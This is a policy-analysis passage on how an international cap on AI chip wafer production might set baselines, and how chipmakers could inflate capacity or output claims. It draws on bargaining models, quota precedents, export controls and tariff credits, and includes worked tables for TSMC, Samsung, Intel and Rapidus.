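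Auctions avoid both problems because nobody needs a baseline and firms buy only what they can use. But producers lose the quota rent. At 5 a unit, 80 units would bring the government 400 a year, and A would pay 240 for the 48 units it would get free under grandfathering. Böhringer, Hoffmann and Manrique de Lara Peñate say in *The Efficiency Costs of Separating Carbon Markets under the EU Emissions Trading* that EU governments approved the carbon market only on condition that the sectors it covered got their allowances free. *Grandfathering*, a review of legal, economic and political research, concludes that free rights based on past use discourage early cuts but can be the only way to get users to negotiate. A government could buy producers' consent by returning the auction money to them, but returning it in proportion to past output would again give them a reason to inflate. An auction within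 one country also does not settle how much each country may sell.

Costello and Grainger propose a way to keep permits free without rewarding overproduction. Under their "Reverse-Grandfathering", a firm receives more rights if it extracted or emitted less beforehand. In their fishing model, this leaves much larger fish stocks than either grandfathering or auctions, because firms start holding back before any limit applies. It works only if firms believe the government will adopt the rule. Firms would also have reason to hide part of their catch, so officials would need to look for underreporting instead of exaggeration. The largest current producers would probably resist it even more than they would an auction.

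### Bargaining without a formula

Even a perfect formula covers only part of a negotiation, because governments also bargain, and what each could do if the talks failed affects what the others will concede. Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, model two regions that expect to negotiate a climate treaty later. Each region first decides on its own how strict to be, for example by choosing how much to invest in clean equipment. The two then bargain over emissions and payments, and each gets what it would have had without a deal, plus a share of the joint gain that depends on its bargaining power. Beccherle and Tirole assume that a lax policy now makes it more expensive to cut emissions later.

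Regions are then laxer than they would be under an immediate treaty. One reason is "brinkmanship". A region with dirty equipment would pollute more if the talks failed, which would hurt the other region and make it more willing to concede. This appeals most to a strong bargainer. The second reason applies to a weak bargainer, which gets little more from a deal than it would without one, so it prepares mainly for the talks to fail. Without a deal it would not have to cut emissions deeply, which makes clean equipment less useful to it. The third reason applies if each tonne does more harm than the last, because a region committed to high emissions would push the other to cut its own if the talks failed.

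Suppose each tonne harms each region by 5. In the version of the model where regions invest in clean equipment, an immediate treaty would make both invest until avoiding one more tonne cost 10, the combined harm to both. If the talks come later, the regions stop investing at 5. Bargaining power affects which motive leads them to invest, but not how much they invest in total. They would also have stopped at 5 if they expected no talks, so in this version expecting a treaty does no harm, and the treaty itself still reduces emissions. In other versions, delayed talks leave emissions higher than no talks at all. The finding that delay is worse than agreeing now is therefore much firmer than the finding that delay is worse than never talking.

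Beccherle and Tirole apply the model to governments that issue permits for future emissions before the talks. Under their basic assumptions, a region would issue none if it could sign a treaty at once or if it never expected one. With talks ahead, it issues some, because the permits commit it to higher emissions if the talks fail. They advise governments that can't yet agree on a treaty to at least agree to limit such permits. Before talks on a production quota, a government could similarly promise its companies future output rights.

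Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, reaches a related result for many identical countries that invest in renewable energy and then bargain over emissions. They agree that each country will use the same total amount of energy, so a country with one more unit of renewable capacity than its neighbour gets one unit less of emission quota. Because countries foresee this and expect the treaty to reduce the damage from climate change, they invest even less than they would without talks.

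In the one-period version, the treaty leaves all n countries worse off than no treaty if clean capacity costs more than n/(n − 1) in the model's units. That threshold is 2 for two countries and about 1.1 for ten. It is lower still with many periods, because the equipment countries don't build would have lasted into later periods. If nine tenths of the equipment survives each period and countries value the next period at 95% of the present one, the threshold drops by about 85%. These results assume that a treaty can bind countries on emissions but not on investment. Harstad acknowledges that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement are only two observations, so the argument rests mainly on theory.

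The same logic probably applies to production quotas, though neither paper models them. A producer with idle plants can threaten to flood the market if talks fail. An early cutoff removes the quota formula's reward for building plants, but not this bargaining advantage. Iraq used similar leverage when it threatened to leave OPEC over its audit.

Harstad's remedy is to make agreements long and to renegotiate them before they expire. The old commitments then stay in force if the new talks fail, so a country that has invested in clean technology can meet them easily and bargains from a strong position, according to a University of Oslo article on his work. Under a production cap, this would make idle plants less useful as a threat, because if talks failed, their owner still could not run them without breaking the agreement. *Climate Contracts* (Harstad 2012) finds that an agreement that must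 be short should set tighter limits to offset the weaker incentive to invest. The disadvantage of a long agreement is that nobody knows what the right limits will be decades ahead, and baselines that suit producers at the start can become badly out of date.

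## What an AI wafer cap would count and what could be inflated first

Cutoffs, averages and audits all require deciding what to count. Oil quotas are measured in barrels a day and fishing quotas in tonnes landed, but nobody has settled how to count AI chips for a quota, and few people have proposed capping them.

### Two proposals and no official talks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only two would cap it.

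The more detailed of the two comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under Article VI, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's executive council, at first just the United States and China, could also limit total annual production if both members agreed.

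The article and its notes give no unit for measuring such a limit and no rule for dividing it among countries or companies. The limit is a small part of the draft, and MIRI's *Summary* leaves it out. The council would aim to allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth in approved uses. A government that wanted a higher cap could therefore argue that its chips wear out quickly, or that it has many approved uses for them, without changing any producer's baseline.

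The choice of baseline could also defeat the purpose of the limit. Scher and colleagues want to stop countries from accumulating spare capacity, because a country with idle plants could leave the treaty and stockpile chips before others reacted. If the council allocated the limit by capacity, countries would gain quota by building those plants.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes something closer to a conventional production quota. Countries or blocs would give quotas to their own chipmakers and coordinate them through an international agreement or an alliance of chip producers. The paper has no formula for the shares either. It takes OPEC and the US Drug Enforcement Administration as models. The latter sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances according to projected legitimate use, so producers under a similar rule would inflate their demand forecasts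 instead of their past output. This would be about as easy as it was for OPEC's members to announce larger reserves.

No official talks reported by late November 2026 concerned a cap on chip output. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two presidents agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They planned to meet again in mid-December.

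The chip disputes between the two governments are about who may buy or rent chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* describes a new accord between Washington and its allies to secure their supply of AI chips. The nearest thing to a call for limits was a September proposal by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the development of the most advanced models. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the idea within days, and that Amodei conceded that a limit both countries could verify might not be possible.

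A proposed export quota suggests how companies might behave under a cap. PC Gamer's *In yet another twist in the US-China chip export fiasco*, citing Bloomberg, reported that US officials were considering a limit of 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips for each Chinese company. A comparable AMD chip would have counted towards the same limit, although its speed and memory differ. Large Chinese companies were expected to apply as several customers, which would have given them several quotas.

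### From a wafer to a finished AI chip

Chip plants, or fabs, measure their activity in wafer starts. A wafer for advanced chips is 12 inches across, and a fab needs roughly three months to build up the circuits on it layer by layer. For the finest layers it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A lithography machine can print at most 858 square millimetres in one step, which is known as the reticle limit. The processor dies in leading AI chips are close to this size, and about 60 of them fit on a wafer.

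Some of those dies will have defects. Yield is the share that work, so a wafer gives 45 working dies at a yield of 75% but only 24 at 40%. Large dies have lower yields than small ones because a speck of dust is more likely to land on them.

A working die becomes an AI chip only after advanced packaging, in which a factory joins one or more dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the dies from sitting idle. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large dies with eight memory stacks, so 45 working dies make at most 22 chips. TSMC also measures capacity for its main packaging method, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), in wafers, but these wafers carry the connections between dies and memory. A figure of 100,000 CoWoS wafers a month therefore can't be compared with 100,000 wafers of processors, and a company could mislead negotiators by quoting whichever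 was larger.

A chip can also pass through several companies and countries. TSMC's plant in Arizona makes advanced wafers but has to fly them to Taiwan for packaging, according to TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS*. These chips would count toward the American baseline if negotiators counted wafers started, but toward Taiwan's if they counted packaged chips. If each government could pick the measure that suited it, both would claim the same chips.

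### Six possible baselines

Suppose two chipmakers each have plants that can process 12,000 AI wafers a month. The established company runs at full capacity with a yield of 75%. The newcomer has orders for only half its capacity, and its yield is 40%. It can get packaging for only half of its working dies, and its finished chips are two thirds as fast as its rival's. It has announced new plants for 24,000 wafers a month, while its rival has announced new plants for 12,000. The table shows the newcomer's share of the total under each baseline.

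| Baseline | Newcomer's share | What it rewards | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing and announced capacity | 60% | Ambitious announcements | Building permits, tool orders, customer contracts |
| Installed capacity | 50% | Buying tools early, assuming they rarely stop | Counts of tools, trial runs |
| Wafers started | 33% | Running wafers whatever they yield | Production logs, purchases of blank wafers |
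| Working dies | 21% | Smaller dies, lenient tests | Test results, shipments to packaging plants |
| Packaged chips | 12% | Many small packages | Memory deliveries, customer receipts |
| Computing power | 8% | Faster designs, generous speed ratings | Tests on sampled chips |

The newcomer's share ranges from 60% to 8% depending on the unit used, even if neither company lies or produces anything extra. Chipmakers would therefore have good reason to fight over the choice of unit before spending money to inflate their counts.

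A fab's installed capacity depends on assumptions about how well its machines run. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a fab has ten EUV machines that each expose 150 wafers an hour and run 80% of the time, and that each wafer needs 20 exposures. The fab can then process 43,200 wafers in a 30-day month. If its owner assumes that the machines run 90% of the time, the calculated capacity rises to 48,600, an increase of one eighth with no new equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors check whether fabs have the capacity they claim. Inspectors could count the machines in a day, but they would need months of operating records to judge whether the 90% assumption is realistic.

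Counting wafers started is the most literal way to apply an AI wafer cap, but it is also the baseline that depends least on what the fab produces. A wafer that enters the line on 31 December counts for the reference year even if the fab scraps it in January. An AI wafer on an old process would count as much as one on the newest, so an owner with idle older lines could fill them with cheap AI designs. Counting finished wafers instead would exclude scrapped wafers, but owners could still inflate their count with wafers from older lines.

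If the cap counted working dies, the producer would partly decide what "working" means, because companies often switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest. The producer could also quadruple its count by splitting one large die into four small ones. Regulators could avoid this problem by measuring the area of silicon sold.

Packaged chips are easier to trace, but the packages are growing fast. TSMC now makes packages with an area of 5.5 reticles and plans to reach 14 by 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. TSMC expects the largest packages of 2029 to carry 48 times as many computing transistors as a high-end package of 2024. A producer would want to sell many small packages during the reference period and a few very large ones once the cap applied. A cap on the number of packages would then do little to limit computing power.

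Computing power is closest to what the treaty's supporters care about. Scher and colleagues already define a unit for it, the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia chip:

total processing performance = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

An H100 scores 15,824 when operations are counted in trillions. The formula includes bit length because chips can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the precision gets the same score, so a producer can't raise its baseline by quoting its speed at the lower precision.

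However, this measure gives chipmakers credit for work they don't do. TSMC's baseline would rise when Nvidia designed a better chip, even if TSMC processed the same number of wafers. The MIRI draft would reduce this effect by restricting research into faster chips, but only after the treaty began.

Governments could limit wafers, which inspectors can watch inside a few large plants, but divide the limit among companies by the computing power each had already delivered to customers. To inflate that figure, a chipmaker would have to buy scarce memory, package the chips and find someone to take them. But a newcomer like the one in the example would get almost nothing, and its government might refuse to sign.

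### Capacity that may double in a year

Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processor dies for AI chips. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC's two most advanced processes, 3nm and 2nm, were in short supply, along with CoWoS packaging. TSMC plans to build or expand nine fabs a year, twice its earlier pace, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2 nm'de gaza basıyor*, and five 2nm fabs are coming into operation.

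Packaging estimates are more detailed, though most come from analysts and the Taiwanese press rather than the companies. The table gives them in wafers a month. Intel's method, EMIB-T, doesn't use the same kind of wafer, so analysts have converted its capacity into CoWoS terms.

| Packaging capacity | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, estimates cited by TrendForce | over 106,000 | 227,000 (target) | – |
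| TSMC, market talk in July 2026 | – | at least 200,000 | – |
| TSMC, Taiwanese press | 130,000 at year end | – | 260,000 at year end |
| Intel, Taiwanese analysts | – | 15,000–20,000 | 40,000–45,000 |

The first row comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, the second from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), and the others from TecnoAndroid. The two figures for 2026 are 24,000 wafers apart. One may be an average for the year and the other a year-end rate, which is plausible in an industry growing this quickly. But a company could raise its baseline by more than a fifth by using the higher published figure.

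The choice of cutoff date would matter even more. If TSMC's packaging capacity grows steadily from 106,000 to 227,000 in a year, it rises by about 46% every six months. Delaying the cutoff by six months would therefore add more to TSMC's baseline than most of the inflation in the earlier cases. Delay would help Intel more, because its share of the two companies' combined capacity would rise from 6–9% in 2027 to 13–15% in 2028, if these forecasts are right.

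Growth like this would also make a capacity race very hard to recognise. By July 2026, TSMC's expected need for equipment had reached 1.9 times its original estimate, because demand for AI chips had accelerated. Nobody was negotiating a cap at the time, but if talks had been under way, an outsider could easily have mistaken the same orders for a rush to win quota.

### What could be inflated in weeks, months and years

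The next table lists the main methods in order of how long they would take. The times for packaging tools come from the trade press. The other times are rough estimates based on how fabs work.

| Method | Time needed | Main limits | Records that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing new plants | Weeks | Credibility | No tool orders, permits or power contract |
| Relabelling mixed-use wafers as AI | Weeks | The definition of an AI chip | Chip designs, memory purchases |
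| Running more low-yield wafers | 3 months or more | Spare lines, cost of the wafers | Test results, scrap, unsold dies |
| Switching lines from phone chips to AI | 3 to 6 months | Finished AI designs, memory, packaging | Orders from both sets of customers |
| Adding packaging lines | 9 to 18 months | Packaging tools, testers, memory | Tool makers' deliveries |
| Building a fab | Several years | EUV machines, construction, power | Satellite images, tool deliveries, electricity use |

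Relabelling is possible because no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, as Scher and colleagues admit. They leave the exact definition to an annex. Server processors and gaming graphics chips can do some AI work, and a producer would want regulators to count them as AI chips during the reference period. Once the cap began, it would want regulators to leave them out, because only AI wafers would use up its quota.

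Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers of AI accelerators and 10,000 of server processors a month, and each producer's quota is 80% of its baseline. If the owner gets all 20,000 wafers counted as AI in its baseline, its quota is 16,000. If it then persuades regulators that server processors don't count toward the cap, it can make 16,000 wafers of accelerators a month, 60% more than before, even though the cap was meant to cut production by 20%. Regulators could prevent this by fixing the definition of an AI chip before they collect any data, and using the same definition to set baselines and enforce the cap. Chips that carry a lot of HBM would be the easiest to classify, since phone chips don't use it.

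Running low-yield wafers costs more because TSMC would have to displace paying customers to make room for them. It is reportedly considering surcharges for customers who want more than their allocated capacity. A company with idle lines, like the Chinese refrigerant makers, would incur only the cost of materials, energy and wear.

Switching lines is more attractive for a company whose fabs are full. Nvidia and Apple dominate the same advanced capacity at TSMC, so a fab can often move from phone chips to AI chips without buying new lithography machines. The switch requires new masks, the stencils that print a particular design, and about three months to process the first wafers. Customers already compete for this capacity, and Chen reports that Amazon's chip business recently obtained more of TSMC's 3nm capacity as it develops more AI chips. A switch during talks would therefore not by itself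 be a sign of gaming.

If the baseline counted wafers or dies, the packaging shortage wouldn't stop a chipmaker from inflating it, because the chipmaker could store the dies and package them later. If it counted packaged chips, the chipmaker would run into the shortage at once. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS packaging capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

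New packaging lines take longer because tool makers have full order books. Chen gives lead times of at least seven to nine months, and the tools then have to be installed and tuned. Testing is also an obstacle because a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, so a company could add packaging lines and still wait for testers. Hiring outside firms doesn't always save time. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, recently agreed to make a component of CoWoS packages for TSMC, but it doesn't expect to increase production until the first half of 2028.

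A new fab would rarely be ready in time if the talks were short, but treaty talks can last for years, as the jack mackerel negotiations did. Companies could also speed up fabs already under construction by equipping them sooner.

Because the supply of EUV machines is limited, chipmakers in such a race would compete for places in ASML's queue. A chipmaker that took early delivery of a machine would raise its own installed capacity and delay a rival's, even if it had no immediate use for the machine. The MIRI draft would strengthen the incentive to take delivery early, because once the treaty was in force, companies could buy chipmaking equipment from abroad only with the executive council's unanimous approval.

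### Records that chipmakers don't control

Inspectors would learn the most by comparing a chipmaker's figures with those of its suppliers and customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have chipmakers log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof register. Inspectors would then compare production figures with factory logs, customs documents and the purchases of large cloud companies. To go undetected, a false entry would have to be consistent with all of these.

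Memory deliveries offer an especially simple check on claimed chip output. A company that claims to have made a million Blackwell-type chips in the reference year would have needed eight million stacks of HBM. If the memory makers delivered only six million, the company could have made at most 750,000 chips, unless it had stacks left from earlier years. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM at present, so inspectors would have few accounts to examine. But Samsung also makes processors, and for those it could be the source of both the chip and memory figures, so inspectors would need evidence from someone else.

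Customer receipts would confirm that chips existed and worked, but the public record has gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Inspectors with a legal right to see invoices should be able to trace more. But customers are not neutral, because a chip designer that relies on one manufacturer gains if that manufacturer gets a large quota. The designer might bring orders forward or confirm a purchase it meant to cancel.

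Electricity use is harder to fake but less informative. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends electricity monitoring and satellite images as ways to verify that a fab has shut down. These methods would also expose a plant that its owner counted as working but had never equipped, though they would not show whether a busy fab was making phone chips or AI chips, or how many of the chips worked. Inspectors would have to see designs and test results to find that out, and those are among a chipmaker's most valuable secrets.

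Many of these checks would work less well in China. US and Dutch restrictions keep ASML's EUV machines from Chinese fabs, so inspectors could learn little about those fabs' capacity from ASML's deliveries. They couldn't rely on TSMC's records either, because Chinese suppliers are building a separate supply chain. According to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), the research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026. A cap that covered these suppliers would require access to Chinese toolmakers, memory plants and customers, and China would probably demand the same access to TSMC's suppliers and customers.

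## How chipmakers would probably respond to talks on a cap

No government has rationed AI wafers, so the closest evidence comes from other restrictions that chip companies could see coming. The United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Since 2025 it has also threatened tariffs on imported chips, with relief for companies that build plants in America. In those years Chinese fabs bought far more tools than before, and TSMC promised far larger American plants. It is hard to say how much of this the restrictions and tariff threats caused.

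### Tools bought before the export controls

The US House Select Committee on the CCP collected sales figures from the five largest chip toolmakers: ASML, Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Its report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, found that customers in China spent $38 billion with them in 2024, up 66% from about $23 billion in 2022. China provided up to 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024, and 36% at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

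The next table shows ASML's machine sales in billions of euros. The totals come from *Financial performance* in ASML's 2024 annual report, and China's shares come from Counterpoint Research's *ASML’s 2024 Revenue Hits Record High, Logic Segment to Lead in 2025*. The figures exclude servicing, so China's share is higher than in the committee's figure.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to China | 6.4 | 8.9 |
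| Sales to the rest of the world | 15.6 | 12.9 |
| Total (rounded) | 21.9 | 21.8 |
| China's share | 29% | 41% |

Sales to China rose by 40% while sales to everyone else fell by 17%, partly because several customers elsewhere postponed new fabs.

In MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2024 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, attributes the high Chinese sales of 2023 and 2024 to a backlog from 2022, when ASML couldn't meet demand. The backlog explains when the machines arrived, but it doesn't rule out stockpiling, because it doesn't explain why Chinese customers had ordered so many. They may already have feared tighter controls. They also had state money to spend. China's main chip fund has recently invested at least another $48 billion, and the government has wanted a self-sufficient chip industry since at least 2015.

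The timing gives some support to Fouquet. A last-minute rush before the United States tightened its controls again in December 2024 should have raised China's share of ASML's machine sales, but the share was 36% in the second half of that year, below the full-year average. Counterpoint Research expected it to fall to the low 20s in 2025, mostly because ASML had worked through the backlog and only partly because of export controls. Some of the purchases were probably stockpiling, but measuring how much would require the order dates, and sales figures are based on delivery dates.

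Some buyers may also have avoided the controls by changing who placed the order. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Lam Research may have moved some sales from restricted Chinese companies to newer ones that the US government had not yet restricted. Regulators who set quotas company by company would have to watch for similar shifts between companies.

A Chinese fab that stockpiled a machine in 2023 did so because it might not be able to buy one later, whereas a producer trying to inflate its baseline benefits from a machine only if the rules count it. Stockpiling can still raise a baseline. If a cap counted installed capacity, tools that a fab had stockpiled years earlier would raise its baseline at no further cost. Talks on a cap would also lead cloud companies to stockpile AI chips before they became scarce, and their orders would raise chipmakers' output during the reference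 period even if no chipmaker was trying to win quota.

### Tariff relief for plants that companies have only planned

A proposed American tariff policy comes closer to a baseline, because it would tie a company's duty-free imports to the capacity it builds or plans. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported a proposal to make chipmakers produce as many chips in the United States as their customers import, or face tariffs. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Weighs 1:1 Rule on Domestic vs. Imported Chips* (2025) explains that a company that committed to making a million chips in the United States would earn credit for a million, and that it and its customers could import chips without tariffs until the plant opened. The White House had not confirmed the details, according to Tomás, in *US mulls 1:1 chip production rule*.

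In January 2026, Taiwan obtained more generous terms on tariffs under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, a Taiwanese company building a plant in the United States may import up to 2.5 times its planned American capacity duty-free during the approved construction period. Once the plant is finished, the company may import 1.5 times the new capacity duty-free.

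If officials count in wafers, a company planning a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could import 50,000 a month duty-free while it builds. Afterwards it could import 30,000 and make 20,000 in the United States, for the same total. It therefore gets the full benefit as soon as officials approve its plan, years before the plant makes anything. Planning for 40,000 wafers would double the allowance. These allowances have no fixed total, so one company's larger plan doesn't reduce another's allowance. A cap set as a percentage of baselines would work in much the same way.

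The fact sheet lists no penalty for a company that builds less than it planned. *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (Okun, 2026) describes the relief as tied to verified expansion, so strict checks could still deter empty promises. But the terms remain vague. In May, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported that Taiwan's vice premier had asked Washington to clarify the exemption quotas.

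For now, the allowance saves nobody any money. The president's January proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), put a 25% tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips and exempted those for American data centres. Under the proclamation, wider tariffs might follow, with relief for companies that invest in domestic production. A government review of the data-centre market was due on 1 July but had not appeared by late August (Stan, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, 2026). As of 26 November, Washington had still not announced the wider tariffs (The Straits Times, *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*).

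The first tariff left importers no time for a final rush, because the president signed the proclamation on 14 January and it took effect just after midnight. By August 2025 he had reportedly suggested chip tariffs of up to 300%, so importers had earlier warning. But because of the exemption, companies that stocked up on AI chips for American data centres would have saved no duty.

TSMC originally committed $65 billion to its American plants, then raised this to $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents the latest increase as a result of the deal with Taiwan.

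The department has an interest in attributing the increases to its own deal, and the dates only partly support that explanation. The July increase came six months after the deal. The March 2025 increase came six months before the press reported the 1:1 proposal, so the threat of tariffs may have encouraged it, but credit for planned plants probably didn't. TSMC had also announced a third Arizona fab in 2024, when the US government proposed a subsidy of up to $6.6 billion, according to NIST. Demand could explain all of these increases, because a company growing as fast as TSMC needs more plants whatever the tariff rules are. Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs* reports that TSMC's sales rose 51% in the third quarter of 2026 and that it expected growth of 61% in the fourth.

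The sums promised are also a poor guide to capacity. TSMC's first $165 billion was to pay for eight facilities, or about $21 billion each, and the latest $100 billion is to pay for four, at $25 billion each, so part of the increase may reflect higher costs or different kinds of plant. The national pledge is vaguer. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion, but Focus Taiwan reported that the agreement set no deadline and that it was unclear whether the sum included TSMC's earlier $165 billion. BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand* points out that the two governments also describe Taiwan's credit guarantees differently, with Taipei saying "up to" $250 billion and Washington "at least" that amount.

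The terms clearly reward large plans, but TSMC's plans can't show whether companies exaggerate in response, because TSMC had good reason to expand anyway. If a company with weak sales announced a huge plant soon after the terms appeared, that would be stronger evidence of exaggeration.

American officials may apply the idea more widely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in September that he favours tying tariff relief to investment in American plants. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) also cites a Politico report that officials were considering separate tariff rates and quotas for individual countries, with guidance for their main chipmakers. If talks on an AI wafer cap began, American negotiators would already be used to counting plants that haven't been built yet.

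### What each chipmaker would gain from a higher baseline

Everything from here on is inference. Assume that a cap would cover four companies, leaving Chinese fabs aside. TSMC starts 900 of every 1,000 AI wafers, in line with its estimated 90% share of the most advanced AI dies. For simplicity, Samsung starts 70, Intel 30 and Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer, none. Each quota is worth $10,000 a year per wafer for ten years, or about $67,000 today at a discount rate of 8%.

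The table applies the earlier formula to a fixed cap of 800 wafers and to a cap that gives each company 80% of its baseline. It shows the largest loss each company should accept on one extra wafer in the reference year if the cap is certain to come.

| Company | Quota gained per extra wafer, fixed cap | Largest loss worth taking, fixed cap | Largest loss worth taking, 80% of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
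| TSMC | 0.08 | $5,400 | $53,700 |
| Samsung | 0.74 | $49,900 | $53,700 |
| Intel | 0.78 | $52,100 | $53,700 |
| Rapidus | 0.80 | $53,700 | $53,700 |

Suppose it costs $10,000 to run a wafer nobody wants through an idle line. Under the fixed cap, Samsung should run one once it sees about a one-in-five chance of a cap, while TSMC shouldn't even if the cap is certain. Under the percentage cap, TSMC gains as much quota per wafer as any other chipmaker, but it also has the most to lose from a lower price.

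Under a fixed cap, TSMC has much more to gain from arguing for an early reference year than from inflating its own baseline. Adding 100 wafers to its baseline would raise its quota by only about 7, while its rivals adding 100 wafers between them would lower it by 65. An early reference year would protect TSMC from that loss, and it would give up almost nothing in return.

If countries received the quotas, Taiwan and the United States might disagree about how to set them. Taiwan would gain from counting past wafers, nearly all of which TSMC made there, while the United States would gain from counting the plants that TSMC has promised to build in Arizona. TSMC could end up with a similar total either way, so it could support whichever government offered better terms.

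A percentage cap would also make announcing new plants very valuable to TSMC. Elon Musk's companies are planning Terafab, a giant chip plant, and TSMC has discussed joining, though nothing has been agreed. Analysts at Morningstar estimate that matching Terafab's full scale would triple TSMC's effective capacity. If announced plants counted and TSMC's baseline tripled from 900 to 2,700, its quota would rise from 720 to only 771 under a fixed cap, but to 2,160 under the percentage cap, more than twice what the whole industry makes.

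Samsung would prefer negotiators to count capacity rather than past AI wafers, because it also makes phone chips and could switch some of those lines to AI. SEMI reported that Samsung's preliminary US award of $6.4 billion in 2024 was to help pay for two advanced fabs in Taylor, Texas, among other facilities. These fabs would count for more if the reference year were late, or if the rule included plants under construction.

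Samsung is also one of the three HBM makers. If negotiators counted packaged chips, Samsung could raise its share by keeping more HBM for its own chips and selling less to TSMC's customers. It would lose profitable sales, and the other two HBM makers would make up part of the shortfall, so this would be worthwhile only if Samsung had enough finished dies of its own.

Intel would gain from a late date too, since analysts expect its packaging capacity to more than double between 2027 and 2028. It also has an unusual interest in how an AI chip is defined, because it makes its own server processors. Suppose Intel starts 100 wafers of server processors and TSMC starts 200. If the baseline counts these wafers, Intel's share rises from 3% to 10%. As with any relabelling, Intel benefits only if regulators later leave server processors out of the cap.

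Rapidus would receive nothing under any rule based on past output, however generous the cap. heise online's *Lithography systems* (2025) describes it as a state-funded start-up that bought its first lithography machines at the end of 2024 to prepare a 2nm process. Rapidus and the Japanese government would therefore push to have announced plants counted or part of the cap reserved for newcomers. The jack mackerel talks offer a precedent, because states that had not fished in the first two reference years could still count ships that arrived in the third.

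If Rapidus got 50 planned wafers into the baseline for every 1,000 the industry now makes, its quota under the fixed cap would be 38 wafers, and 34 of these would come out of TSMC's quota. If companies could lease their quotas, Rapidus could rent those 38 wafers of quota back to TSMC for $380,000 a year without building the plant. A newcomer's plan should therefore earn no quota until the plant has produced something that customers want.

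### How much is left to inflate when the lines are full

The main reason to doubt all this is that AI chip production is already growing about as fast as it can. TSMC is short of capacity for its most advanced processes and for packaging, toolmakers have long order books, and memory is scarce. Chinese refrigerant makers could inflate their output because half their plants stood idle, but a full fab has no idle lines. On this view, companies could inflate their claims but could do little to inflate output or capacity.

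In the first year, at least, TSMC could start more AI wafers only by taking capacity from phone chips or other products, and those customers already pay well. It could still bring new fabs forward, but its ordinary expansion already does that.

The argument is weaker for other producers. A company can have idle lines in the middle of a boom if customers don't trust its process. ASML's annual report describes this kind of divide between producers in 2024, when competition among contract chipmakers led some customers to introduce new processes more slowly and postpone fabs. That evidence is two years old, and stronger demand may have filled some of the lines since. But a weak producer's remaining idle lines are the cheapest place to make wafers to raise its recorded output, and the formula rewards small producers most.

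The packaging and memory shortages would limit such a producer only if the baseline counted finished chips. If it counted wafer starts, the producer could start more wafers on idle lines and on lines used for phone and server chips, then store the dies.

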